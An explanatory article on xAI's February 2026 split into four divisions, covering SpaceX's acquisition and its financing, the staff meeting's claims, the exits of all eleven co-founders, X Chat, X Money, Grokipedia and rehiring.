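# The February 2026 reorganization of xAI into four divisions

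## What was xAI, and why did SpaceX buy it?

xAI is an American artificial intelligence company that Elon Musk founded in March 2023. It makes Grok, a chatbot and the family of AI models behind it. On 2 February 2026 SpaceX, Musk's rocket and satellite company, bought xAI. Eight days later, at a staff meeting, Musk presented a new structure that split xAI's product work among four teams: one for the Grok chatbot and its voice mode, one for coding, one for the image and video generator Imagine, and one for Macrohard, a project to have AI do the work of entire companies. The company has since changed its name twice, to SpaceXAI in July 2026 and to SpaceXSI in October.

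Musk started xAI with eleven researchers, all of whom had left by the end of March 2026. Their chief engineer, Igor Babuschkin, had worked at DeepMind, Google's AI laboratory. Musk announced the company in July 2023 and said it would build an AI that put truth ahead of political correctness, which he considered dangerous in AI. The first version of Grok followed in November 2023 as a feature for paying subscribers of X, the social network formerly called Twitter, which Musk had bought. xAI had added more products by early 2026. *XAI Blasts Off*, a news analysis from the education company DeepLearning.AI, lists separate Grok products for coding, speech and video, and a version named Spok that xAI had built for SpaceX, one of its first corporate customers.

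X merged with xAI on 28 March 2025 in a share exchange that valued X at $33 billion, after subtracting $12 billion of debt, and xAI at $80 billion. According to SpaceX's *Amendment No. 1 to Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026), owners of X received 2.776 shares in a new parent company, X.AI Holdings, for each share they held, and owners of the old xAI received one for one. A company files an S-1, which includes its accounts and a list of risks, with the US securities regulator before an initial public offering (IPO), its first sale of shares to the public. Reuters reporters noted in KSL's *SpaceX acquires xAI in record-setting deal* that xAI gained X's data and a ready channel to users. It also took on debt left over from Musk's $44 billion purchase of Twitter in 2022. Tech Brew (2026) recalled that many observers had regarded the merger as a rescue of X by xAI, and less than a year later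 they described SpaceX's purchase of xAI in much the same way.

### Why AI models need so many chips

A large language model such as Grok produces text by repeatedly predicting the next token, a short piece of text such as a word or part of a word. The model contains billions of adjustable numbers, called parameters, which start out random. In training, a computer feeds the model real text, has it predict the next token, measures the error, and adjusts the parameters slightly to reduce that error. After training on trillions of tokens, the model can write fluently and has learned much of what the text contained. Developers then train it further on narrower material, such as answers that human graders preferred, or mathematics and programming problems whose solutions a computer can check.

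Developers buy chips by the hundred thousand because training a large model takes so many calculations. By a common rule of thumb, training takes about six calculations per parameter per token. A model with 200 billion parameters, trained on 20 trillion tokens (round numbers for illustration, not Grok's), would therefore need 6 × 200 billion × 20 trillion, or 2.4 × 10²⁵, calculations. An H100, the Nvidia processor that became the standard AI chip in 2023, manages roughly 4 × 10¹⁴ calculations a second in practice. At that rate, the training would take about 1,900 years on one H100 and about a week on 100,000 working together. Developers need more computing than this in total, since they run many experiments for every model they release.

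Companies often state their computing power in H100 equivalents instead of the number of chips, because newer chips do more work than an H100. A chip that does twice as much work as an H100 counts as two. xAI's own chips are mainly in Colossus, its group of data centers in and around Memphis, Tennessee.

Grok also costs money to run after training. To answer a question, the model runs once for every token of the answer, a stage engineers call inference. Each run takes about two calculations per parameter, so in the example above a 1,000-token answer occupies one H100 for at least a second. The cost of one answer is small, but answering many millions of questions a day is expensive.

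AI agents raise the cost further. An agent is a model that uses tools or a computer to carry out a task over many steps. It might open a file, change a line of code, run the program, read the error message and try again. Every step produces more tokens and adds to the text the model must process. A million-token job would take the same chip more than 15 minutes. Two of the four teams that Musk announced in February, coding and Macrohard, were to build agents.

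xAI was spending nearly $1 billion a month on data centers, chips and other investments, according to NDTV's *Elon Musk's xAI Merger Poses Bigger Threat To OpenAI, Anthropic*.

### Tesla's $2 billion

Until February 2026 that money came from lenders and private investors. xAI sold investors preferred shares, which give their holders first claim on the company's assets if it fails. The price rose quickly, from $21.65 a share in the third round (Series C) to $36.56 in the fourth and $75.46 in the fifth, according to SpaceX's filing. By the end of 2025, investors other than SpaceX held preferred shares that had originally sold for about $31.7 billion. SpaceX had invested in xAI well before acquiring it, buying about 55 million preferred shares in the fourth round. Those shares would have cost about $2 billion at the issue price.

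Tesla, the electric car maker that Musk also runs, invested $2 billion in xAI's fifth funding round, which raised $20 billion. Tesla disclosed the investment to shareholders on 28 January 2026 (Mathews, 2026, *Tesla reveals $2 billion investment in Elon Musk’s xAI*). It had signed the agreement on 16 January, and told shareholders that it was investing on the same market terms as the other participants, according to Electrek's *Tesla invests $2 billion in Elon Musk’s xAI cash furnace* (2026).

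The investment was contentious because Musk led both Tesla and xAI. Some Tesla shareholders were already suing him, arguing that he had breached his duty to Tesla by founding xAI. Tesla's board also went ahead with the investment even though a nonbinding shareholder proposal to authorize it had failed in November 2025. About 1.06 billion votes were in favor and 916.3 million against, but the proposal failed because Tesla's bylaws count abstentions as votes against, according to Storyboard18.

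Tesla's investment in xAI was still awaiting regulatory clearance when SpaceX bought xAI, so Tesla never became an xAI shareholder. The merger turned its claim on xAI shares into a claim on SpaceX shares. SpaceX issued those shares, which came to less than 1 percent of SpaceX, on 12 March 2026.

### The deal of 2 February 2026

SpaceX announced the purchase five days after Tesla's disclosure. A person familiar with the deal told Reuters that it valued SpaceX at $1 trillion and xAI at $250 billion, and Bloomberg's *Musk’s SpaceX Combines With xAI at $1.25 Trillion Valuation* (2026) gives the same figures from its own sources. By those figures, xAI accounted for a fifth of the combined company's value. The deal was the largest corporate takeover on record, surpassing Vodafone's $203 billion purchase of the German company Mannesmann in 2000.

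The terms in SpaceX's filing rule out the figure of $125 billion for xAI that has also circulated. SpaceX gave 0.1433 of a SpaceX share for each xAI share, or $75.46 in cash to eligible xAI staff who preferred it. If the two were worth the same, one SpaceX share was worth $75.46 ÷ 0.1433, or about $526.60, which agrees with the price of just under $527 in The Decoder's account. SpaceX issued 443.4 million shares, worth about $233 billion at that price, and paid $2.9 billion in cash, for a total of about $236 billion. That total excludes the xAI shares SpaceX already owned, and employees' unexercised stock awards may explain much of the remaining gap to $250 billion. Cash made up a little over 1 percent of the total, so press reports that described the purchase as all-stock were nearly right. All these share counts and prices predate SpaceX's five-for-one stock split in May 2026.

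It is unclear how reliable the $250 billion valuation is, because Musk held a majority of the votes in both companies and the price did not come from bargaining between independent parties. It did have some outside basis, since $75.46 a share was exactly what investors had paid in xAI's fifth round. SpaceX, by contrast, had aimed for $421 a share in a December sale of existing shares, and the merger terms two months later valued its shares a quarter higher. The increase favored SpaceX's existing shareholders, because at $421 xAI's owners would have received more, about 0.18 of a SpaceX share for each of theirs.

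### The stated reason and the financial one

Musk explained the purchase in a statement on SpaceX's website, and *Elon Musk merges SpaceX with xAI (and X)* (Peters, 2026) reproduced much of it. AI depends on large data centers that need enormous amounts of power and cooling, and Musk maintained that meeting this demand on the ground, even in the near term, would cause hardship for communities and the environment. Sunlight is nearly constant in orbit, or as Musk put it, "It's always sunny in space!" (Fortune, 2026). SpaceX has the rockets to put computers there and experience running thousands of satellites, while xAI has the models that would run on those computers. Musk estimated that orbit would be the cheapest place to run AI within two to three years. The plan called for a network of up to one million satellites, according to Scientific American.

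Engineers dispute whether such data centers can work at a reasonable cost, partly because it is hard to get rid of heat in a vacuum. SpaceX has nevertheless tied some of Musk's pay to building them. In March 2026 it replaced a stock award he held at xAI with about 302 million restricted SpaceX shares. To receive them all, Musk has to raise SpaceX's market value to $6.565 trillion and complete data centers beyond Earth that can deliver 100 terawatts of computing power a year. The award is weak evidence of a near-term plan, because another of Musk's SpaceX awards depends on a colony of a million people on Mars.

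Outside observers mostly gave financial reasons for the deal. Bloomberg's *Musk’s SpaceX Merger Provides Lifeline for Debt-Ridden xAI* (2026) described a company with billions of dollars in debt, well-funded rivals and little revenue, much of which came from Musk's other businesses. Regulators were also examining xAI after Grok had spread sexualized images. SpaceX had made a profit of about $8 billion in 2025, by Tech Brew's figures, but xAI was spending $1 billion a month, or $12 billion a year. The larger benefit to xAI was SpaceX's planned IPO, which could raise up to $50 billion. As part of SpaceX, xAI could use the proceeds without having to persuade investors on the strength of its own finances.

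Holger Mueller of Constellation Research, an analyst cited by SiliconANGLE (2026), saw few benefits that required a merger, since the two companies could have explored joint work without one. The Spok contract partly supports his view, because SpaceX had been using xAI's models as an ordinary customer. By contrast, Daniel Hanson of the investment firm Neuberger Berman thought that owning the whole chain, from rockets to AI models, could give the company a competitive advantage, though Musk's timetable surprised him.

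SpaceX's next moves fit the financial explanation better. In March 2026, a month after the purchase, it borrowed $20 billion from banks and used $18.9 billion of it to pay off loans and bonds of X and xAI. Some of the xAI debt had carried interest of 12.5 percent a year, while the new loan's rate was at most 1.75 percentage points above the benchmark rate at which banks lend. SpaceX evidently considered the saving worth an early repayment penalty of nearly $1.2 billion. By contrast, it gave 2028 as the earliest date for its first computing satellites.

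## What did Musk announce at the February meeting?

Musk presented the four teams at a staff meeting on the evening of Tuesday, 10 February 2026. The New York Times listened to the meeting, and Conger and Mac (2026) reported on it in *Elon Musk wants to build an AI satellite factory on the moon*. xAI posted a 45-minute video of it on X the next day. The video includes the remarks that the Times quoted from the live meeting, and BusinessGhana's *xAI lays out interplanetary ambitions in public all hands*, a reprinted TechCrunch article, distinguishes the Tuesday night meeting from the Wednesday posting. Bloomberg's *Musk Restructures xAI’s Teams After Co-Founders Depart* (2026) wrongly dates the meeting to Wednesday, and Oreskovic (2026) repeats the error in *Elon Musk reorgs xAI amid talent X-odus*.

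Companies rarely publish such meetings, and BusinessGhana suggests the Times report may have prompted xAI to publish this one. xAI may also have planned to publish it from the start, since speaker after speaker invited people outside the company to apply for jobs.

According to an AI-made transcript of the video, *Elon Musk Reveals xAI's Insane Supercluster & SpaceX Moon Mission Secrets* (2026), Musk spoke for about four minutes, first on xAI's achievements and then on the new structure. Members of the four product teams then spoke for nearly 14 minutes. The engineers behind the software, chips and buildings followed for almost 13 minutes, some of them by video link from Memphis. The last eight minutes covered X and Musk's plans for data centers in orbit and a satellite factory on the Moon.

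### Four divisions and five shared layers

Musk called the four divisions "application areas" and said that "infrastructure layers" lay beneath them. The presentations covered five such layers.

| Part of the company | Leader | Work |
|---|---|---|
| **Divisions** | | |
| Grok and voice | Aman Madaan | The main Grok model, the chatbot and its voice mode |
| Coding | Manuel Kroiss, working with Guodong Zhang | Models that write and debug software |
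| Imagine | Guodong Zhang | Image and video generation |
| Macrohard | Toby Pohlen | Agents that operate a computer, and eventually do the work of whole companies |
| **Shared layers** | | |
| Product infrastructure | Not announced | Logins, the website, outside developers' access to the models, reliability |
| Expert tutors and Grokipedia | Diego Pasini | Training data and grading by human specialists; the AI-written encyclopedia |
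| Machine-learning and data infrastructure | Manuel Kroiss | Software for training and running models |
| Computing and networks | Not announced | Keeping the chips in Memphis running and connected |
| Physical plant | Not announced | Designing and constructing the data centers |

The transcription software garbled several speakers' names, but a Reuters story carried by DZRH News, *Musk reorganizes xAI after SpaceX merger and ahead of blockbuster IPO* (2026), lists the division leaders. Pasini's role comes from *SpaceX and xAI* (Wayt, 2026), an organization chart that The Information published later that month. Reuters lists Zhang only as head of Imagine, but at the meeting Zhang also described working with Kroiss on coding.

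The reorganization merged Grok's separate chat and voice teams. Otherwise the presenters mostly described work already under way, so the reorganization mainly changed who was responsible for it. Three of the four division leaders, Kroiss, Zhang and Pohlen, were co-founders. *xAI*, a chart from November 2025 (Wayt, 2025), listed Zhang and another co-founder, Tony Wu, as two of the company's most important figures, both of whom Musk had promoted that year. Wu announced his resignation the day before the meeting.

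A division decides what a model should be able to do and turns the model into a product, while the shared layers supply what every model needs. Suppose the coding division wants a model that is better at finding faults in large programs. The division chooses the kinds of tasks the model will practice. Tutors with the relevant expertise write examples and judge the model's answers. Engineers in the machine-learning layer train the model, partly by reinforcement learning, in which the model attempts a task many times and the software adjusts it toward the attempts that succeeded. The computing and network engineers keep the chips working during training. The product infrastructure team then connects the finished model to the website and to outside customers' software, and fixes the service if it fails, including at night.

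One engineer's account of training Grok 3, an earlier model, explains why xAI would not want each division to build all this for itself. The training ran on 100,000 H100 chips that had to finish each step together, about every five seconds. The software had to keep the training going even if a chip burned out or a network link dropped during a step. At 30,000 chips, the engineers found that their software could not do this, and they rewrote almost half of it. Only about seven people worked on that system. Four divisions with separate systems would have needed four such groups, and few engineers have experience at that scale.

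All four divisions draw on the same chips and specialists, so someone has to decide whose work goes first. Nobody at the meeting explained how xAI would do that. Kroiss was in an awkward position as head of both the coding division, which executives had declared a priority, and the machine-learning software on which the other three divisions depended. The arrangement could speed up coding, since Kroiss could change the training software to suit it, but it gave the other divisions reason to worry that their work would have to wait.

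### The comparison with an organism

Musk attributed the reorganization to xAI's growth. He told staff that the few dozen people in a new company can talk to one another, but a company of several hundred needs more structure. He compared this to an embryo, which starts as a single cell and then develops organs and limbs. He added that some people suit the early stages of a company better than the later ones, and thanked those who had left. According to Oreskovic, Musk wrote in a post on X that the reorganization was meant to speed up execution.

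Arithmetic supports the first part of this. A group of 30 people contains 435 pairs, few enough that everyone can know roughly what everyone else is doing. A group of 300 contains 44,850. Splitting the 300 into four teams of 75 leaves 11,100 pairs within the teams, and a few leaders can handle most of the contact between them. Companies often reorganize for this reason as they grow.

However, growth does not explain why xAI chose these four divisions or why it reorganized that week. Musk had to reassign responsibilities anyway because Wu had resigned, as had Jimmy Ba, a co-founder who had led research and safety teams and who left on the day of the meeting. The remark about early-stage people is also hard to reconcile with the appointments, because Musk had just put three of the company's earliest employees in charge of divisions. All three had left by the end of March.

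In March, Musk gave a less flattering explanation, when Fortune (2026) reported him as saying that xAI had not been built right the first time. That implies a faulty design rather than the normal development of an embryo growing limbs. Both accounts can be partly true, since a loose structure that works for 30 people may fail at 300. But the later one suggests that by February xAI's problems went beyond size, and that the four divisions had not solved them.

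### Velocity and acceleration

Musk also compared xAI with competitors that he said were five, ten or even twenty years old and had larger teams and more resources at the start. He told staff that a technology company's velocity and acceleration matter more than its position at any one time. He argued that whoever moves fastest in a field will end up leading it, and that xAI was moving faster than anyone else.

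Musk's argument holds only if xAI keeps improving faster than its rivals. The time it needs to catch up with a rival is the gap between them divided by the difference in their rates of improvement. If a rival is 12 points ahead on a test and improves by three points a month while xAI improves by four, xAI catches up after 12 months. But if the rival speeds up to four points a month halfway through, xAI stays six points behind.

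To measure velocity, xAI would have needed to give its own models and its rivals' the same test under the same conditions on at least two dates. Measuring acceleration, the change in velocity, would have taken at least three. The test would also have to be hard enough that the leading models were not already near the maximum score, where everyone's progress looks slow.

Nobody presented measurements of that kind. Many of the figures described xAI's position, which mattered less by Musk's own argument. He said xAI ranked first in voice, image and video generation, and forecasting. Imagine's staff compared their 6 billion images in 30 days with 1 billion from Nano Banana, Google's image generator, but that only compares volume at roughly a single point in time.

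Other figures described change, but only at xAI. Imagine's team said it had gone from no relevant code to nearly 50 million videos a day in six months. That growth is impressive, but a newcomer can move quickly by following methods that others have already worked out, and this advantage fades as it catches up with the leaders. Musk's strongest case was voice. A presenter said that xAI had no voice product in September 2024, when OpenAI already offered one, and that xAI surpassed OpenAI after six months of development. If so, xAI moved faster than OpenAI for a time, though the presenter gave no scores. Musk also cited Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, as saying that no company gets computing power running faster than xAI. Huang, who sells chips to all the main competitors, was comparing their speeds, but in construction and not in improving the quality of their models.

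Musk also said that common public tests do not really indicate usefulness, though he had opened the meeting by citing leaderboards. He said the only evaluation that matters is whether human experts in a field find Grok's answers correct and extremely useful. This is a reasonable standard, and the tutors' layer existed partly to apply it, but he reported no results from those experts.

Kroiss told staff that Grok's current coding model was helping to train the next one, and that this put xAI on a path to recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems build better AI systems. If he was right, a company with a better coding model today will also improve faster, so a company that starts behind in coding has more to overcome than Musk suggested.

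### X, X Chat and X Money

xAI had owned X since 2025, but X was not one of the four divisions, and Nikita Bier, its head of product, presented it separately. Bier said that X had just passed $1 billion a year in recurring subscription revenue, and he credited a sales push over the holidays. Companies usually calculate this figure by multiplying the latest month's subscription income by twelve. Sacra, a research firm that covers private companies, puts X's combined advertising and subscription revenue at more than $3.3 billion a year at the end of 2025, so subscriptions would have made up roughly 30 percent of the total.

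Bier also said that January had been X's best month ever for engagement and that new users were spending 55 percent more time a day in the app than six months earlier. He largely credited the team that had rebuilt the recommendation algorithm. BusinessGhana notes that the AI-generated explicit images that spread on X in the same period likely also drove up engagement. Bier's figures do not separate the two effects.

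Bier spoke of more than a billion people across the company's apps. Musk then clarified that this many had the X app installed, and that about 600 million used it in an average month. The Times could not verify the 600 million. Quartz cites much lower estimates of daily use from the web analytics firm Similarweb, with about 125 million people using the mobile app and 145 million visiting the website. The total is about 270 million, or fewer if some people use both. Musk told staff that he eventually expected well over a billion daily users, at least four times that total.

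He planned to get there by adding services until people could live their lives on X if they wanted. One was X Chat, an encrypted replacement for Twitter's old direct messages, with audio and video calls and disappearing messages. Musk said that a separate X Chat app would follow within a few months, that xAI would publish the code, and that the service would have no hooks for advertising.

The app arrived roughly on time, first on iPhone and then, at the end of June, on Android (Mirchandani, 2026, *XChat finally lands on Android, bringing encrypted messaging beyond X*). On 1 September, X invited businesses to build automated customer service agents that work inside chats, according to MediaPost's *X Wants Brands To Make Their Own Chatbots* (2026). This did not break Musk's promise, because the agents are not advertisements, but it opened a private messaging service to companies.

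Two weeks later the app was gone from Apple's store, as Hall (2026) noticed on 14 September in *XChat, X’s standalone messaging app, currently unavailable on App Store*. A week after that, Hutchinson (2026) reported in *XChat disappears from app stores* that it was gone from Google's store too. The messaging service itself continued. On 24 September, Darth Sahara (2026) described a new X Chat feature in *Илон Маск запустил X Numbers*, on the Russian technology site iXBT. The feature let people reach each other without a phone number and without following each other. It is unclear whether the separate app had returned by December.

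X Money, a payment service, was the more ambitious plan. Musk wanted it to become the central place for all of a person's money. In February only employees could use it, and he expected a limited test with outside users within a month or two, then a release to X users worldwide. After an invitation-only test, X Money had its general US launch on 27 July (Hall, 2026, *X Money officially launches in the US with Apple Wallet support*), but only for paying subscribers (Washenko, 2026, *X Money begins limited US rollout*). *Elon Musk launches invite-only X Money with a Visa debit card* (ABC News, 2026) compares it to a bank account, with a debit card, a 6 percent yield and immediate transfers between users.

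By November, X was testing transfers from X Money to individual bank accounts in 27 countries and territories, including India, Mexico and the United Kingdom. EconoTimes' *X Money Beta Offers Bank Wires to 27 Countries and Territories* gives a limit of $15,000 a day and a fee of $1.65 plus 0.65 percent, or $8.15 on a $1,000 transfer. Sending money abroad from an American account is useful, but it falls well short of the worldwide service Musk had described.

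### Grokipedia

Musk also had large hopes for Grokipedia, an online encyclopedia written by Grok to rival Wikipedia. Staff said at the meeting that it had grown from nothing to about six million articles, compared with about seven million in the English Wikipedia. Much of that growth came from copying Wikipedia's articles, to which Grok added material, according to Techdirt's *Elon Musk’s Grokipedia Quietly Stopped Updating In April. Basically No One Noticed* (2026).

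Musk predicted that Grokipedia would become a hundred times more comprehensive than Wikipedia, and more accurate. Measured by number of articles, that would be about 700 million. xAI staff also wanted Grokipedia to provide a large, reliable store of knowledge inside the company's data center, which Grok 5, a future model, would need to answer questions without searching elsewhere.

Grokipedia stopped updating in April, two months after the meeting. *Grokipedia sin actualizar* (2026), from Spain's Qué!, reported that in August the site still advertised six million articles but its page of recent edits was empty. The pause undercut the effort to compete with Wikipedia. It also undercut the plan for Grok 5, because a chatbot cannot get current facts from an encyclopedia that is not updated. Updates had resumed by the end of September, when Grok checked the articles on Barack Obama and Musk,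 according to Monakhova's *Grok снова начал проверять статьи в ИИ-энциклопедии Илона Маска* on the Russian business site RB.RU.

Grokipedia still had accuracy problems in November. Its articles about Adair prompted *Elon Musk’s Grokipedia is littered with mistakes* (Adair, 2026), an article for the journalism site Nieman Lab that reported many errors. But Adair also found that the AI was good at finding details in obscure online sources, and suggested that Wikipedia could learn from this.

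## Who left, who was dismissed and who was hired?

The other eleven co-founders had all left xAI by 27 March 2026, less than seven weeks after the February meeting. The first three left one at a time between mid-2024 and August 2025. The remaining eight left in the first three months of 2026, five of them after the meeting.

| Co-founder | Role or background | Left | Reason given or reported | Next |
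|---|---|---|---|---|
| Kyle Kosic | Infrastructure | Mid-2024 | – | OpenAI |
| Christian Szegedy | Former Google engineer | February 2025 | – | – |
| Igor Babuschkin | Chief engineer | August 2025 | To support AI safety research | Babuschkin Ventures, then River AI |
| Greg Yang | Formerly at Microsoft | January 2026 | Health | Unofficial adviser to xAI |
| Tony Wu | Head of the reasoning team | 9 February 2026 | "Next chapter" | – |
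| Jimmy Ba | Head of research and safety | 10 February 2026 | To rethink the "big picture" | – |
| Toby Pohlen | Head of Macrohard | 26 February 2026 | – | – |
| Zihang Dai | Researcher | Week of 9 March 2026 | – | Epochal |
| Guodong Zhang | Head of Imagine | 12 March 2026 | Reportedly lost his main duties | Epochal |
| Manuel Kroiss | Head of coding | About 25 March 2026 | – | Epochal |
| Ross Nordeen | Close aide to Musk, formerly at Tesla | 27 March 2026 | – | – |

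Pohlen stayed 16 days after the February meeting, Zhang 30 days and Kroiss about six weeks. *X-odus* (Nolan, 2026) gives the dates of the first six exits, and *Most xAI original co-founders have left since 2023* (AI Directory, 2026) gives Pohlen's.

The date of Kroiss's exit is the least certain. Business Insider reported on Wednesday, 25 March that he had told people he was leaving, and later that Nordeen had left that Friday, according to AI News' *Elon Musk’s last co-founder reportedly leaves xAI* (2026), a copy of a TechCrunch article. Tech.az's *The last co-founder of xAI has also left* gives 26 March for Kroiss. The 25 and 26 March dates are when the news came out, and his last day at work may have been different. But on 28 March, The Next Web's *All 11 xAI co-founders have now reportedly left Elon Musk’s AI company* (2026) counted him among those who had left.

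The report of Nordeen's exit also comes from Business Insider. The Asia Business Daily's *All 11 xAI Co-Founders Leave Company After Three Years* supports it by noting that his xAI employee badge had disappeared from his X profile.

### Resignations, layoffs and the March review

Press reports often did not distinguish among people who resigned, people who lost their jobs in the February reorganization, and people whom xAI dismissed after managers from SpaceX and Tesla reviewed the staff.

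Wu and Ba announced their departures on X. The Deep Dive's *xAI Confirms Layoffs During Reorganization as Half of Founding Team Departs* counts at least ten engineers who announced exits within the same week, but some had left weeks earlier, so the figure overstates how many left at once. Nolan found that at least six researchers, besides the two co-founders, had left over the previous few weeks. Senior managers had been leaving for longer. Within a year xAI had lost its general counsel, its chief financial officer and its head of product engineering, and Linda Yaccarino had stepped down as chief executive of X.

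Farewell posts don't reliably show who resigned, because people who have just lost their jobs often write similar posts. Musk wrote on X on 11 February that the reorganization had "unfortunately required parting ways with some people". Gairola (2026) noted in *Elon Musk Addresses xAI Exodus, Announces Reorganization* that Musk did not specify how many people this affected or whether they had left voluntarily. Neither Musk nor xAI published a figure for the February layoffs.

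It is also unclear whether Wu and Ba left because of the reorganization or the reorganization happened because they left. Bloomberg described Musk as restructuring the company after their exits. But Musk wrote on the Wednesday that xAI had reorganized "a few days ago", which would mean the change happened around or before Wu's resignation on the Monday. Neither Wu's reasoning team nor Ba's research and safety teams became a division. The new structure may have left Wu and Ba without comparable jobs, or Musk may have chosen not to make their teams divisions because they were leaving.

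Months before the February 2026 reorganization, xAI carried out a much larger, unrelated layoff that is sometimes confused with it. In 2025 the company dismissed at least 500 data annotators, who sort and label the material used to train Grok. Outlook Business' *Elon Musk’s xAI Lays Off at Least 500 Staff* describes how managers called workers into individual meetings about their projects the week before. xAI cut off their access to company systems as soon as it notified them of the dismissals, but promised to pay them until their contracts ended or until 30 November.

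The third group lost their jobs by mid-March 2026. Musk had brought in managers from SpaceX and Tesla, whom the Financial Times called "fixers", to examine xAI's work. They dismissed several employees whose work they judged inadequate, according to *Musk ousts more xAI founders as AI coding effort falters, FT reports* (Babu, 2026), a Reuters summary of the Financial Times article. LatestLY's *Ross Nordeen Exits xAI* reports staff cuts in the image generation and AI agent teams, which correspond to Imagine and Macrohard. Again, no total is available.

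The March dismissals were officially based on reviews of individual performance, whereas in February Musk had said that a growing company needed a new structure. Many of the people reviewed had received new responsibilities only a few weeks earlier, so the reviewers were probably assessing work done before the reorganization.

Zhang's exit was somewhere between a resignation and a dismissal. Two people familiar with the decision told the Financial Times that Zhang had taken the blame for problems with the coding product and that Musk had relieved him of his main duties. Zhang then told colleagues he was leaving. Besides running Imagine, he had worked on coding with Kroiss, who stayed about two weeks longer. Haotian Liu, who had worked closely with Zhang, left at about the same time, according to Bloomberg Law's *Musk Pledges to Rebuild xAI as Another Co-Founder Departs* (2026).

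In the broadest count, The Information reported that more than 50 researchers and engineers working on Grok's models had left since SpaceX bought xAI. That number excludes the co-founders. It combines layoffs, firings and resignations, so we can't tell from it how many people resigned.

### Reasons for leaving

In February, Musk explained the departures by saying that some people suit the early stages of a company better than the later ones. Wu's farewell post offers some support for this. He wrote that "a small team armed with AIs can move mountains", and Orland (2026), in *Grok-maker xAI loses another co-founder*, suggested that this might hint at why he was leaving a company that had grown so large.

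The three division leaders who left next fit that explanation less well, and in March Musk instead blamed the way xAI had been built. He compared the rebuilding to an earlier one at Tesla (Quiroz-Gutierrez, 2026, *Elon Musk admits xAI ‘wasn’t built right’ as only 2 co-founders remain*).

Pressure at work is a better-supported explanation, particularly for the exits in March. According to the Financial Times report that Babu summarizes, researchers were leaving because Musk's "extremely hardcore" demands had burned them out or because rivals had offered them more. Staff also complained that the upheaval was damaging morale and holding the company back. The Next Web's *Elon Musk is tearing xAI down to build it back up* likewise cites insiders who blamed burnout and Musk's management style. These people were anonymous, and the articles draw partly on the same reporting, so they are not independent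 confirmations. Two people did describe a specific event, Zhang's loss of his duties.

The pressure had begun before the reorganization. Ba resigned after tensions within the technical team over demands to improve the models' performance, according to SatNews' *SpaceX Consolidates xAI Operations Amid Co-Founder Departures and Cultural Realignment* (2026). Nolan, also citing the Financial Times, writes that there was further frustration because Grok's "companions", characters users can chat with, had attracted less use than Musk expected.

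SatNews also describes a clash between xAI's research culture and SpaceX's rigid schedules. That may have mattered later, but SpaceX had owned xAI for only two weeks when the article appeared, and four of the co-founders had left before the purchase. The explanation fits Nordeen especially poorly, because he had managed technical programs for Tesla's self-driving team and knew how Musk worked long before the purchase.

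A former employee who left earlier in 2026 told The Verge that many people at xAI were disillusioned by the company's focus on sexual content and its disregard for safety (Field, *What’s behind the mass exodus at xAI?*). This is one person's account of colleagues' views, and none of the eleven co-founders is known to have given these concerns as a reason for leaving.

Co-founder Igor Babuschkin left xAI to found Babuschkin Ventures, an investment firm for AI safety research, according to Verdict's *Igor Babuschkin exits xAI to create AI safety investment company* (2025). He said that a meeting with Max Tegmark, a researcher who had called for a pause in AI training, had affected him deeply. The Decoder's *A conversation with Max Tegmark inspired xAI co-founder Igor Babuschkin's shift* reports that Grok had recently caused several scandals, but that Babuschkin did not directly connect them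 with his decision.

Ba's reason was much vaguer. He praised xAI's mission and predicted that self-improving AI systems would probably be running within twelve months. He then wrote that he wanted "to recalibrate my gradient on the big picture" (The Decoder, *Half of xAI's co-founders have now left Elon Musk's AI startup*, 2026). In machine learning, a gradient shows which way to adjust a model's parameters, so Ba seems to have meant that he wanted to reconsider his direction. According to Outlook Business' *Elon Musk Loses Half of his xAI Founding Team*, neither he nor Wu gave a reason.

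Money could have made leaving easier. eWeek's *Six xAI Co-Founders Exit Amid Grok Controversy, SpaceX Merger* predicted that more founders would cash in their stock options after the merger, but gave no evidence about any particular person. This was possible because SpaceX had offered eligible xAI staff cash for their shares, but it is unclear how much of the money, if any, went to co-founders. Leaving can also be expensive, since employees usually forfeit stock awards they have not yet worked long enough to earn.

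*Three xAI co-founders launch Epochal to teach AI to predict the future* (Constantin, 2026) reports that Zhang, Dai and Kroiss launched Epochal on 24 November 2026, and that Zhang put $100 million of his own money into it. His ability to fund a company is weak evidence that money drew him away from xAI, because Musk had reportedly taken away his duties before he left.

At least four of the eleven have since founded companies, which may suggest that they left to start something new. Three founded Epochal, and Babuschkin started River AI, which raised $1.1 billion in August 2026. However, Epochal appeared eight months after its founders left xAI, so they could have thought of it after leaving.

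Epochal wants to teach AI to forecast events, a field in which Musk told staff in February that xAI ranked first. It is hard to train models on past events because the internet they learn from already contains the outcomes. The company's first product, Time Portal, lets an agent browse the web as it looked at a chosen moment in the past 30 years, on a computer whose clock and software match that date. To test it, Epochal had agents forecast 347 open questions from the prediction markets Kalshi and Polymarket. Weeks later, agents answered the same questions again through Time Portal. The two sets of forecasts had a correlation of 0.98, where 1 is perfect. If later news had leaked into the archive, the second set should have moved toward the actual outcomes.

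### Hiring

xAI was recruiting even as it let people go. Several speakers at the February meeting appealed for applicants, and Musk wrote the next day that the company was "hiring aggressively". His post invited people to join if they liked the idea of mass drivers on the Moon. A mass driver is an electromagnetic launcher, which Musk wanted to use to send satellites into space from a lunar factory. The appeal suited people who shared his long-range plans, but it offered little to a researcher worried about working hours or about who would be in charge next month.

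A month later, on 13 March, Musk wrote that xAI had denied many talented people an offer or even an interview over the past few years, and he apologized. Particle.news' *Musk Begins xAI Rebuild After Founder Exodus and Coding Shortfalls* reports that Musk and Baris Akis, whom it identifies as head of talent, would go through past interview records and contact promising candidates again. Babu reports that recruiters were already calling people xAI had turned down, often offering better pay than before.

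Going back to past applicants was a sensible way to hire quickly, since xAI already had their applications and interview notes. It also amounted to admitting that the company had selected poorly before. xAI probably had to offer better pay, because many good candidates would have found other jobs by then. It is unclear how many accepted.

xAI also hired people directly from competitors, including Andrew Milich and Jason Ginsberg from Cursor, a company that makes AI coding software.

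### How large was xAI?

xAI reportedly had 1,200 employees in March 2025, according to Orland. That figure very likely includes data annotators, who were the company's largest team, and it predates the dismissal of at least 500 of them. It is therefore a bad estimate of how many people worked at xAI in February 2026, and an even worse one of how many were building its models.

Comparisons with OpenAI and Anthropic have the same problem, because AI companies get much of their annotation from outside contractors, who do not appear in their headcounts. If xAI employs 500 annotators and a rival buys the same work from a supplier, xAI looks 500 people larger even if it has no more researchers. A fair comparison would count only researchers and engineers and exclude X's staff.

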